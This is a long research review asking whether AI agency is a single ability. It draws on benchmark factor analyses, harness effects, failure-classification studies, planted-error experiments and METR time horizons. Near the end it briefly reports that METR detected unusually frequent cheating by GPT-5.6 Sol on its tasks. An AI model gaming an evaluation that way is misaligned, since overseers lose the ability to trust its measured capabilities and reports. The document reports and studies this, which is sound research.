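
The developers named each ability based on the benchmarks that depended on it most and on the other abilities least. For "Agentic Capabilities", these were GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro, in which a model works through long tasks instead of answering questions. The other three abilities were fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, and "Legacy QA", whose benchmarks are mainly older question-answering tests.

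Only 6% of the possible scores existed. The index had to estimate four abilities from about six scores for the average test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The developers therefore added two priors, which are assumptions combined with the data. One required experts to be at least as good as generalists, and committees at least as good as their members, on every ability, but the runs still differed with this prior alone. The other made it likely, though not certain, that each new release in a model family improved on the one before. With both priors, all ten runs produced the same four axes.

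The ten runs still differed in where they placed some test-takers on the agentic axis. Four runs placed the groups of people much lower than the other six did, and also placed 18 older or smaller models differently. Both sets of placements fitted the scores equally well. The newest models' positions hardly changed, but the agentic axis was the least stable of the four axes.

The best evidence for several abilities is that the index predicted scores left out of the fit better with four axes than with one. The developers compared versions by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities each gave to those scores. Four axes with both priors beat a single axis by about 1,000 points (standard error 33), which is far too large a gain to be chance, and beat four axes without priors by about 107 points (standard error 18).

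It doesn't measure how distinct agency is, though, because any of the extra axes could have produced it. Some of it probably comes from including people, whose profiles differ greatly from those of models. Some may come from the older question-answering tests, which no leading model has taken recently. A version with three axes did 191 points worse than the one with four, but its runs split between two solutions with different axes, so the loss can't be attributed to the lack of an agentic axis.

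The formula is also compensatory, meaning that strength on one dimension can offset weakness on another. The developers tried a non-compensatory version, which might have suited agent tasks better, but the calculation did not converge.

### What an agentic axis might measure

Even a well-established axis would need interpreting, because agent benchmarks share features other than agency, and many of them involve code. If the axis that SWE-Bench Pro helps to define is really coding ability, agents that are good at it may be no better at handling insurance claims. Burnham's component is harder to explain as coding ability, since its largest weights are on office work and operating a computer. But that also suggests that the two analyses found different dimensions, although both look "agentic".

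A rough cluster analysis of 27 benchmarks, also based on Epoch's data, gives further reason to doubt that agent tasks form a dimension of their own. It grouped several agent benchmarks with chess puzzles, which only require a model to find the best move. It grouped other long programming tasks with research mathematics and abstract puzzles. The first group may reflect thinking several steps ahead, and the second may reflect how hard the tests are. However, many pairs of benchmarks had too few models in common to give much confidence in either group.

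Long context is another candidate. An agent's record grows with every turn, so an agent may fail because the model handles long inputs poorly. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) required agents to keep working until their records reached a set length. Accuracy usually improved at first, then levelled off or fell, and with longer records agents failed some tasks they had solved with shorter ones.

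Skill with long inputs probably doesn't fully explain the agentic axis. On MathHay, a test of mathematical reasoning over long documents, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 64% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 32%. Claude led 55% to 40% on a sample from SWE-bench Verified, but the sample had only 50 tasks. That lead is about 1.5 standard errors, so the change in ranking is suggestive at best. A better test would give models the finished record of an agent's work, ask questions about it, and check whether the agentic axis remains after controlling for those scores.

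The component might also reflect one company's training choices. If the five Claude models share a profile because Anthropic trained them in similar ways, they are closer to one observation than to five. Repeating Burnham's analysis without them would show whether the component also separates other companies' models. If it didn't, the component would still describe a real difference between products, but it would be poor evidence that agency is a natural dimension of ability.

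### Separating the model from the harness

Differences in harnesses could produce an agentic axis even if models differed in only one ability. A good harness raises a model's scores on agent tasks but doesn't affect its scores on exam questions answered without one. If some companies pair their models with better harnesses, agent scores will diverge from exam scores, and a factor analysis that treats each row as a model will show this as a difference between models. The Harbor-Index paper attributes its second component to the harness, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

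Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried to measure the two contributions separately. They used results from four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, GSO and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of tasks at a computer's command line. Different leaderboards rarely include the same combination of model and harness, but they often share a model or a harness. The researchers therefore gave each its own ability and added them:

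P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_harness − difficulty).

For example, they estimated the ability of Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.61, the harness Terminus 2 at −0.49 and the harness Claude Code at −0.71. On a task of difficulty 2, the formula gives Opus 4.5 a 53% chance of success in Terminus 2 and 47% in Claude Code.

Ge and colleagues tested the formula on combinations of model and harness that were not in the data used to fit it, although each model and harness appeared there separately. They measured the probability that the formula would rate a randomly chosen success as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure, for which guessing scores 0.5. The formula scored 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Much of this accuracy came from differences in task difficulty, because predicting each task's average success rate, regardless of the agent, scored 0.852 and 0.839. The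 formula still achieved most of the possible improvement over that baseline, since a version fitted to all the data, including the held-out results, scored only 0.949 and 0.935.

Models differed more than harnesses overall, with abilities ranging from −5.01 for GPT-3.5 to 3.66 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the top 15 models spanned only about 2.0, while all but one of the 72 harnesses fell within a range of about 2.6, so among strong models the choice of harness might matter about as much as the choice of model. The harness range is probably too wide, though, because 46 of the harnesses appeared only once, and the estimate for a harness that appeared only with a strong model could include some of that model's ability.

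The data barely test whether the model's ability and the harness's ability combine by addition. On SWE-bench Verified, the sum scored 0.939 at predicting hidden results, but using only the larger or only the smaller ability scored 0.937. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, each model appeared with only about three harnesses on average. Ge and colleagues warn that the two contributions may stop being independent as developers train models together with specialised harnesses.

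An experiment by Li and colleagues provides some evidence of this kind of dependence. They gave ten models the same tasks in two setups, one with only the tools for that type of task and another with the tools for every type. Switching to the larger set of tools reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score by 7.0% and GPT-5's by 22.7%. On customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, GPT-5 fell from 60% to 32% while Claude went from 49% to 48%, which put Claude ahead. If the setup had changed every model's ability by the same amount, their order could not have reversed. With 50 tasks, GPT-5's original lead could be luck, but the difference between a 28-point fall and a 1-point fall is harder to attribute to chance.

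### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest example of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that agents play without instructions. The agents have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people take.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so badly on the benchmark. After each action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a list of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had older material summarised instead of deleted, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

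OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. ARC Prize replied, according to the technology news site The Decoder, that a standard setup without any company's special features makes comparisons fair. The dispute was partly about whether that setup was neutral or relied on an older interface that put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted harness preserves hidden reasoning and summarises long records. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets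 Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The harness also changed how much reasoning effort affected the score. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none".

Neither of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores measures its "true" agency. The 100% score shows that the model can work out the rules and plan efficiently, so a lack of those abilities can't explain the 30 points it loses on the standard setup. The loss must involve what the model carries from one turn to the next. It may be poor at choosing what to write down, or it may be unused to working this way, since OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. A low score for one subskill in one harness could likewise reflect a mismatch between the model and the harness.

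Models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 and its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, can be explained without a separate agentic ability. ARC-AGI-2 consists of static puzzles that require no exploration. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Gemini 4 Argon has 91.3% and 97.46%. The stronger model leads on both tests, so a single ability could produce these scores if ARC-AGI-3 is harder and separates models more sharply. Different harnesses could also account for some of the gap.

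### Why a separate axis could still have parts

Future research could remove these doubts by testing many companies' models in the same harness and finding an agentic axis that remains after accounting for coding and long context. That would show that agency is distinct from other abilities, but not that it is a single skill, because whole-task benchmarks mix the subskills together.

To see why, imagine that planning and recovery vary independently and equally across agents. One benchmark's score is 0.6 × planning + 0.4 × recovery, and another's is 0.4 × planning + 0.6 × recovery. The correlation between the benchmarks is

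(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.92.

A single component would explain 96% of the variance in the two scores, even though an agent's planning ability would be unrelated to its ability to recover. If every benchmark weighted planning and recovery equally, one component would explain all of the variance. The two subskills can be distinguished only when some tests depend much more on one than on the other.

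Existing agent benchmarks sometimes rank models differently. With tools chosen for each type of task, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 45% to 16% at finding obscure facts on the web, a lead of about five standard errors. Claude had a smaller and less certain lead at repairing software. If that reversal holds up, one agentic axis is not enough to describe the two models. But the reversal may come from differences in the models' knowledge of the web and of software rather than in their planning or recovery.

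## What counts of agent failures can show

A score on a whole task doesn't measure subskills separately, but a trajectory shows where the agent went wrong. Several research groups have therefore read failed trajectories, sorted the mistakes into types and counted them. If agency has separate parts, two models that fail equally often might fail in different ways.

### How researchers classify failures

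Researchers collect trajectories and look in each failed one for the decisive error, the mistake that led to the failure. They then assign the error to a category and check whether a second annotator, working independently, makes the same choice. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two annotators agree on 80% of failures and would agree on 50% by guessing, κ is 0.6.

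Some researchers derive the categories from the trajectories. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), experts read the work of research agents without a checklist and grouped the failures they saw until no new kinds appeared. A model then labelled all 800 trajectories, and three experts labelled a sample of 50 to check that people could apply the categories consistently.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, instead grouped errors by the part of the agent they seemed to come from. They annotated 200 failures: 100 in a simulated household, 50 on general assistant tasks and 50 in online shopping. Their categories are memory (forgetting which places the agent has visited), reflection (misjudging progress), planning (ignoring a constraint), action (giving a command the wrong parameters) and system (running out of steps or using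 a broken tool). The first four resemble subskills of agency, so counts of these errors could be mistaken for measurements of the subskills.

### Two larger studies

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 trajectories from software repair, command-line work and biological data analysis. Two people looked for the first mistake in each trajectory. They agreed well on whether there was one (κ = 0.77) and on which step it was (κ = 0.73). A model then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and command-line tasks into 88 types in ten families. A second model's labels matched the first's moderately well on the family (κ = 0.66) but poorly on the exact type (κ = 0.30), so only the family counts deserve much trust.

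Action errors made up 45.1% of the mistakes and planning errors 24.0%. The model also labeled each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one. Only 35% of action errors were new, compared with 69% of reasoning errors and 74% of memory errors. Rahman and colleagues conclude that action errors are mostly consequences of earlier mistakes. But because action errors were so common, the new ones still made up a substantial share of all mistakes, about 16%.

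In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,184 failed runs on 89 command-line tasks, by seven models from 2025 in three harnesses. They assigned each run a single decisive error, which came at step 7 in the median run, and classified it by its cause:

| Category | Cause of the decisive error | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | Acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
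| | Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading output | 4.4% |
| | Carrying on despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Lacking knowledge | 24.0% |
| | Carrying out a reasonable strategy badly | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | An external obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

"Epistemic" here means that the agent had the information it needed but misused it. The two human annotators agreed closely, with κ between 0.78 and 0.94 for the main labels. However, a model had drafted the labels they reviewed, and starting from the same draft could have raised their agreement.

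Rahman and colleagues report mainly bad actions and plans, while Zhao and colleagues report mainly false assumptions, even though most of the trajectories in both studies came from versions of the same command-line benchmark. The findings don't conflict, because Rahman and colleagues counted every mistake and classified it by what went wrong, while Zhao and colleagues counted one mistake per run and classified it by why it happened. If an agent deletes the wrong folder because it is mistaken about which directory it is in, that mistake could be classified as "action" in the first study and "epistemic" in the second.

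### Do equally strong models fail differently?

Even if agency is one skill, some kinds of failure can become rarer faster than others as models improve, which changes the mix. Suppose a task contains two hazards, with difficulties of 0 and 2, and an agent's chance of getting past each is P = σ(θ − b), where θ is its ability and b is the hazard's difficulty. An agent with an ability of 1 fails at the first hazard 27% of the time and at the second 73% of the time, so the first accounts for 27% of its errors. An agent with an ability of 3 fails 5% and 27% of the time, so the first hazard accounts for only 15% of its errors. Failure counts are therefore informative when they compare models with similar overall scores.

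Zhao and colleagues provide one. In the Terminus 2 harness, four models completed between 39% and 41% of the tasks, but the epistemic share of their failures varied:

| Model | Tasks completed | Epistemic share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 58% |
| Devstral 2 | 41% | 57% |

This is weak evidence for many skills. Each share is based on just over 50 failures, and when all four models are tested together, the difference is roughly at the usual 5% significance threshold. Claude's share was also much lower in the other two harnesses, at 64% and 57%. Across all seven models, the correlations in epistemic share between pairs of harnesses are only 0.01, 0.25 and 0.44. A lasting weakness in the model should produce a more stable pattern. But with so few failures per model, chance would move each share by six or seven points,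 enough to hide a stable pattern if there were one.

Other comparisons look more consistent with a single skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 19% of the tasks in the MiniSWE harness and 40% in Terminus 2, while the epistemic share of its failures hardly changed (57% and 58%), so epistemic failures and all other failures both became about a quarter less common. However, only the harness differed in this comparison, and the model was the same. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B had elevated rates in nearly every category of failure, while Gemini 3 Flash had lower rates. We would expect this if one model were better overall, but two models are too few to show whether the pattern is general.

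None of these results comes close to settling whether agency has parts. The epistemic category is also too broad to settle this, because it could include failures of planning, state tracking and error recovery. Two models could have the same share of epistemic failures but quite different weaknesses.

Shares can also mislead because they must add up to 100%. If a developer eliminates planning errors, the share of action errors rises even if their number stays the same. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which compares ways of training software agents, therefore also estimates how often each kind of failure occurs across all tasks.

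### One weakness, three labels

A count of failures is not a count of missing skills. Suppose the telephone company's support agent plans well, sends commands accurately and doesn't give up, but often loses track of which changes it has made and to which line. It fails on three calls:

1. It wrongly believes that roaming is already on for the customer's line, so it draws up a plan that leaves out switching it on. The annotator logs a planning error.
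2. It confuses the customer's line with the daughter's and sends a command with the wrong line number. The annotator logs an action error.
3. It wrongly believes that the final speed test has already come back fast, and closes the call with the fault unrepaired. The annotator logs an abandoned goal.

The tally suggests three weaknesses, none of which is state tracking. A developer who relied on it might train the agent to plan, format commands and persist, although a reliable record of each line would have prevented all three failures. Looking only for the first error in each run doesn't help, because each run has only one visible error.

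Even an annotator who recognised the problem might not record it as state tracking. Zhu and colleagues would probably classify it as a memory error, and Zhao and colleagues as a false assumption. TRAIL, a set of categories reproduced in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), lists state tracking under "Planning and Coordination Errors".

In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed about 10,000 trajectories from seven models on four benchmarks and mapped each type of failure to abilities such as state tracking and self-correction. Some types recurred across benchmarks and model families, so they are less likely to be quirks of one test. But the mapping is an assumption, and counting more trajectories can't test it.

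Mistakes also cause other mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step but 40.4% after a wrong one. For command-line agents, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering may only reflect hard tasks, where every step is more likely to go wrong. But if one false belief leads to ten bad commands, a count of all mistakes will make the agent look ten times worse at acting than at reasoning.

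Counting only decisive errors avoids this problem but creates another, because many failures have no decisive error. In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up gradually. Even when there is a decisive error, it can be hard to identify. *ReCast* (2026) had three models independently name the step that caused each of 1,496 failures. All three agreed on 766, and 384 needed manual review.

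An apparent error may also be harmless. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents recovered by themselves from 725 of 1,403 errors. Sometimes the task is at fault. *Verifying the Verifiers* separates agents' errors from defects in the tasks, and human annotators agreed closely on this distinction (κ = 0.929).

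### Correcting the error and running the task again

Defenders of failure analysis can reply that a diagnosis can be tested by correcting the supposed cause of a failure. If the agent then succeeds, that suggests the diagnosis identified a real cause. In *AgentDebug*, a later version of the work by Zhu and colleagues, feedback on the root cause raised task success by a relative 26%, which would take an agent from 50% to 63%.

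An agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined this in systems where several agents share a task. They repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. Since outcomes can vary this much when nothing has changed, a success after an attempted fix doesn't prove that anyone found the cause of the original failure.

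Luan and colleagues therefore compared several ways of repairing 536 failures. Some restarted the task, with up to three attempts. Others replayed the recorded run up to a chosen step and let the agents continue from there, with one attempt.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again without guidance | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Start again after reflecting on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
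| Continue from a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Continue from a suspicious step, with advice matched to the type of error | 1 | 20.15% |

The targeted method did far better than chance, so the diagnoses contained useful information. But the experiment changed both the step and the advice, so it can't show whether the category of error mattered. Perhaps any sensible advice at that step would have worked. A sharper test would intervene at the same step with advice meant for a different type of error. The categories were also uncertain. Three annotators agreed only moderately on the main one (Fleiss' κ, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.62), and a fourth changed the combined labels in 21% of cases.

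Agents can also pass a task without overcoming the problem that first made them fail. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agents never found the weather records, but on a rerun they guessed 30% from general knowledge, and the benchmark accepted the answer.

The best-controlled test comes from Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*. They used a simulated back office for an online shop, where they could restore the exact state before any step. A second model read a failed run, chose a step and proposed one replacement action. The original agent then continued from there five times. For comparison, it also continued five times after repeating its own original action, which served as a placebo. The score was

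causal repair = success rate after the correction − success rate after the placebo.

On 62 failures that the agents made consistently, the best of 13 diagnosing models scored 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63) and the worst 32.3. The placebo, in which agents resumed from a random step with no correction, was essential because they succeeded 27.7% of the time. *MASIF* (2026) reports that systems of several agents can also recover without a correction. Correcting an error clearly helped in four of its seven set-ups, but in one of the other three, replaying the run without a correction turned 42.1% of failures into successes.

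These experiments show that a correction can cause success, but not that the corrected step was the only cause of failure. In one of Canale and Soulis's cases, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent an incorrect or incomplete email. Nine diagnosing models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts, compared with one after the placebo. Two other models went back nine steps and made the agent look up an order. It then succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none after the placebo. An annotator who blamed the email might log an action error, while one who blamed the missing lookup might log a planning error, and a rerun would support both.

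A successful correction is also evidence about only one run, whereas a subskill should affect many. *ProbeAgent* (2026) partly addresses this by using the explanation of one failure to design tests that might reveal others like it. To find the support agent's common weakness, an experimenter could supply an accurate record of both lines on all three calls, and then separately supply a good plan. If every call succeeded with the record and none succeeded with the plan, the common weakness would be state tracking, even if the annotator had recorded a different cause.

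## Planning, execution and state tracking

Some researchers have studied execution by giving an agent a complete and correct plan, so that bad planning can't explain its failures. Others have divided the work between two models, one that decides what to do and one that does it.

### Execution with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that requires almost no planning or knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct answers are 88 and then 57. The words serve as the plan because they determine the steps and their order.

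The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but larger models lasted longer. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake has an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, so Qwen3-32B must have become less accurate after its nearly perfect first step.

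The task requires models to keep a running total, so it tests state tracking as well as execution. Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy slowly declined when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total. The researchers conclude that managing the state is the main source of error. But models did much better on this version than on the full task, which only adds a lookup that they do almost perfectly. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from doing both at once, which fits Tredoux's point that something has to coordinate separate abilities.

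Execution may not be a single skill either. In an experiment that fixed the total number of steps and varied how many the model had to do per turn, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns. Gemma3-12B did best with the fewest or the most steps per turn and badly in between. Which of two models executes better could therefore depend on how an evaluator divides the steps into turns.

### Planted mistakes

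Accuracy might decline because the model's input gets longer, or because earlier mistakes lead to new ones. The two normally occur together, since a longer input tends to contain more mistakes. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model changed the total by the right amount, so starting from a wrong total didn't count against it.

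Even when their record was entirely correct, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is an effect of length. Larger size largely removed this effect, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their record was correct. But planting wrong answers in the record reduced accuracy even in these models, and planting more reduced it further. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It possibly happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a series of mistakes is most likely to be followed by another.

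Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem. With thinking mode on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their previous answers were all wrong or all right. Other remedies were less successful. Asking Gemma3 models to write out their steps didn't remove self-conditioning. Also asking them to recheck the previous total helped at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped, but this is safe only when those turns contain everything the model needs.

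The success of deletion suggests that thinking models may avoid the bad record rather than resist its influence. The researchers read some of the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. An agent that must consult its record might not get the same protection. The support agent, for example, must do so to remember which phone line it has changed.

A low score at turn 100 would be poor evidence of a separate weakness, because the model might be bad at arithmetic or unable to handle long inputs. The planted-error experiment keeps the arithmetic and the length the same and changes only whether past answers are correct, so errors in those answers must cause the drop. Rahman and colleagues found that agents make far more mistakes just after a mistake, but hard tasks could produce such clusters by themselves. The planted-error experiment avoids this problem because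 the researchers inserted the earlier mistakes, so difficulty can't have caused them.

The remedies were selective too. Increasing model size largely removed the effect of length but not the effect of past mistakes, while thinking removed the effect of past mistakes. This suggests separate abilities, but it isn't a double dissociation. A single ability could still explain the results if a record full of mistakes is a harder test, because greater size could be enough for only the easier test while thinking could be enough for both. Only a crossover would rule out this explanation, such as a small thinking model that does worse than a large non-thinking one with a correct record but better with a flawed one.

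Self-conditioning also can't explain why flawless runs end so early, because a model has no past mistakes to influence it until it makes its first. Larger models can therefore have longer flawless runs and still be vulnerable to their own mistakes. Self-conditioning matters most in tasks where an agent still has a chance to recover from a mistake.

Something similar may happen in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues searched the failures annotated by Zhu and colleagues for agents that kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They estimated that this happened in about 20% of failures on general assistant tasks, 33% in online shopping and 48% in the simulated household. These figures depend on judgements about written descriptions of each failure, so they are much weaker evidence than the results from planted mistakes.

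### From step accuracy to task length

A simple formula shows how strongly small differences in step accuracy affect the length of task an agent can finish. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing H steps is p multiplied by itself H times. To find the length at which it succeeds with probability s, set

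pᴴ = s.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p).

At an even chance of success (s = 0.5), an agent with p = 0.99 can complete −0.6931 ÷ −0.01005 ≈ 69 steps, and an agent with p = 0.999 can complete about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step makes the achievable task about ten times as long. When p is close to 1, the achievable length H is roughly 0.693 ÷ (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length.

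Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps reasoning models could complete in a single turn. They gave each model a whole list of words and searched for the longest list whose total it reported correctly at least 80% of the time. The formula, with s = 0.8, converts each length into an accuracy per step. The last column gives the share of command-line tasks that the same models completed in the Terminus 2 harness, as measured by Zhao and colleagues.

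| Model | Longest list | Implied accuracy per step | Command-line tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% | 40% |

An advantage of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step lets GPT-5 handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini can. But the three models did equally well on real tasks, so reliability at adding numbers can't be what limited them there. An agent at a command line can write a short program to do long sums. Zhao and colleagues also found that the decisive error came at step 7 in the median failed run, long before tiny error rates would matter. Either this kind of execution is separate from whatever limits agents on command-line tasks, or a running sum is too narrow a test of execution to show whether the two are related.

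### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task, which was not true of the models in the running-sum experiment. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a similar model for real tasks, in which an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute the work would take a person. Such an agent would have a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and this alone would predict its success rate on tasks of any length. For example, an agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

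The best-known data for checking this come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. It then gives the tasks to an agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. This horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can run.

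If agents had half-lives, failing at a constant rate throughout a task, their 80% horizon would be ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) = 0.32 times their 50% horizon. METR's figures for GPT-5, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), are 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, whereas a constant rate predicts 44 minutes at 80%. The measured 80% figure depends on the type of curve METR fits. After analysing its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggested that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer and found it hard to rule out 50% longer. Even a 50% increase would put GPT-5's 80% horizon at about 38 minutes, below the predicted 44. GPT-5 therefore fails more often on short tasks than a constant rate predicts, given its record on longer ones.

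The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for an agent. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and gets mixed results on the rest. With a constant failure rate, its chance of success on each of these tasks would be between 40% and 63%. If it tried each task six times, as METR currently does, it would get the same result every time on at most 7% of them, rather than the roughly two-thirds METR reports.

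Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. In a reanalysis of METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, difficulty barely increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Above 30 minutes, it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

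These results count against the idea that one failure rate per minute explains success on long tasks. They are consistent with a single capacity, because in a one-ability model each task can have its own difficulty, whatever its length. They are also consistent with the declining accuracy in the running-sum experiment, because all the steps there were equally hard, whereas METR's tasks vary a great deal and agents can often correct a mistake before it ruins the result.

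The latest time horizons are too uncertain to settle the matter. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and METR considers measurements in that range unreliable. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The range therefore reflects how the model pursues a score as well as how much work it can do. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming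 harder to measure.

### Two dimensions in tests of planning

Huang and colleagues, whose item response models came up earlier, studied whether planning itself is one ability. They used ACPBench Hard, a benchmark of 1,040 questions about small artificial worlds with exact rules, such as one where trucks and planes deliver packages. The benchmark has 130 questions of each of eight types, and a program can check every answer.

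The models belonged to three families, Qwen, Gemma and Granite, and had up to 27 billion parameters. In the first of three conditions they gave only an answer, in the second they reasoned step by step, and in the third they worked as agents in a harness that let them keep files of the states they had visited and the dead ends they had found.

The analysis produced two dimensions, which the researchers call "operational reasoning" and "structural enumeration". Operational reasoning dominates questions about which actions are possible now, what an action changes and where a proposed plan first goes wrong. Structural enumeration dominates questions about what could ever happen. One such question asks for an action that can never become possible. A correct answer is to unload a plane at a location without an airport, but one model named a flight that the plane could have taken immediately.

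Only the first dimension clearly improved with size and reasoning. The table gives estimated effects on each ability. The size effect is for a one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of parameters, and the other two compare each condition with answering directly.

| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +1.81 | −0.39 |
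| Agent with files | +1.97 | −1.19 |

If planning were a single ability, a change that greatly improved models' answers to one kind of question should also have improved their answers to the other, unless the second kind was too hard for any model. Difficulty explains part of the data, since models were right only 2.9% of the time on questions about actions that can never become possible, which leaves little opportunity to detect improvement. But it doesn't explain the whole pattern, because models correctly answered 29% of questions about reachable facts and 25% of questions about facts that must be true at some point in every successful plan.

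The first dimension looks more like state tracking than planning, because an agent keeps its record up to date by working out what each action changes. On that reading, the study separates tracking the state of a world from searching through its possibilities, and its results match those of the running-sum experiment, where larger models and reasoning also helped with tracking. The support agent needs both abilities, since it has to work out what switching on roaming will do and then whether any sequence of changes could restore the customer's data.

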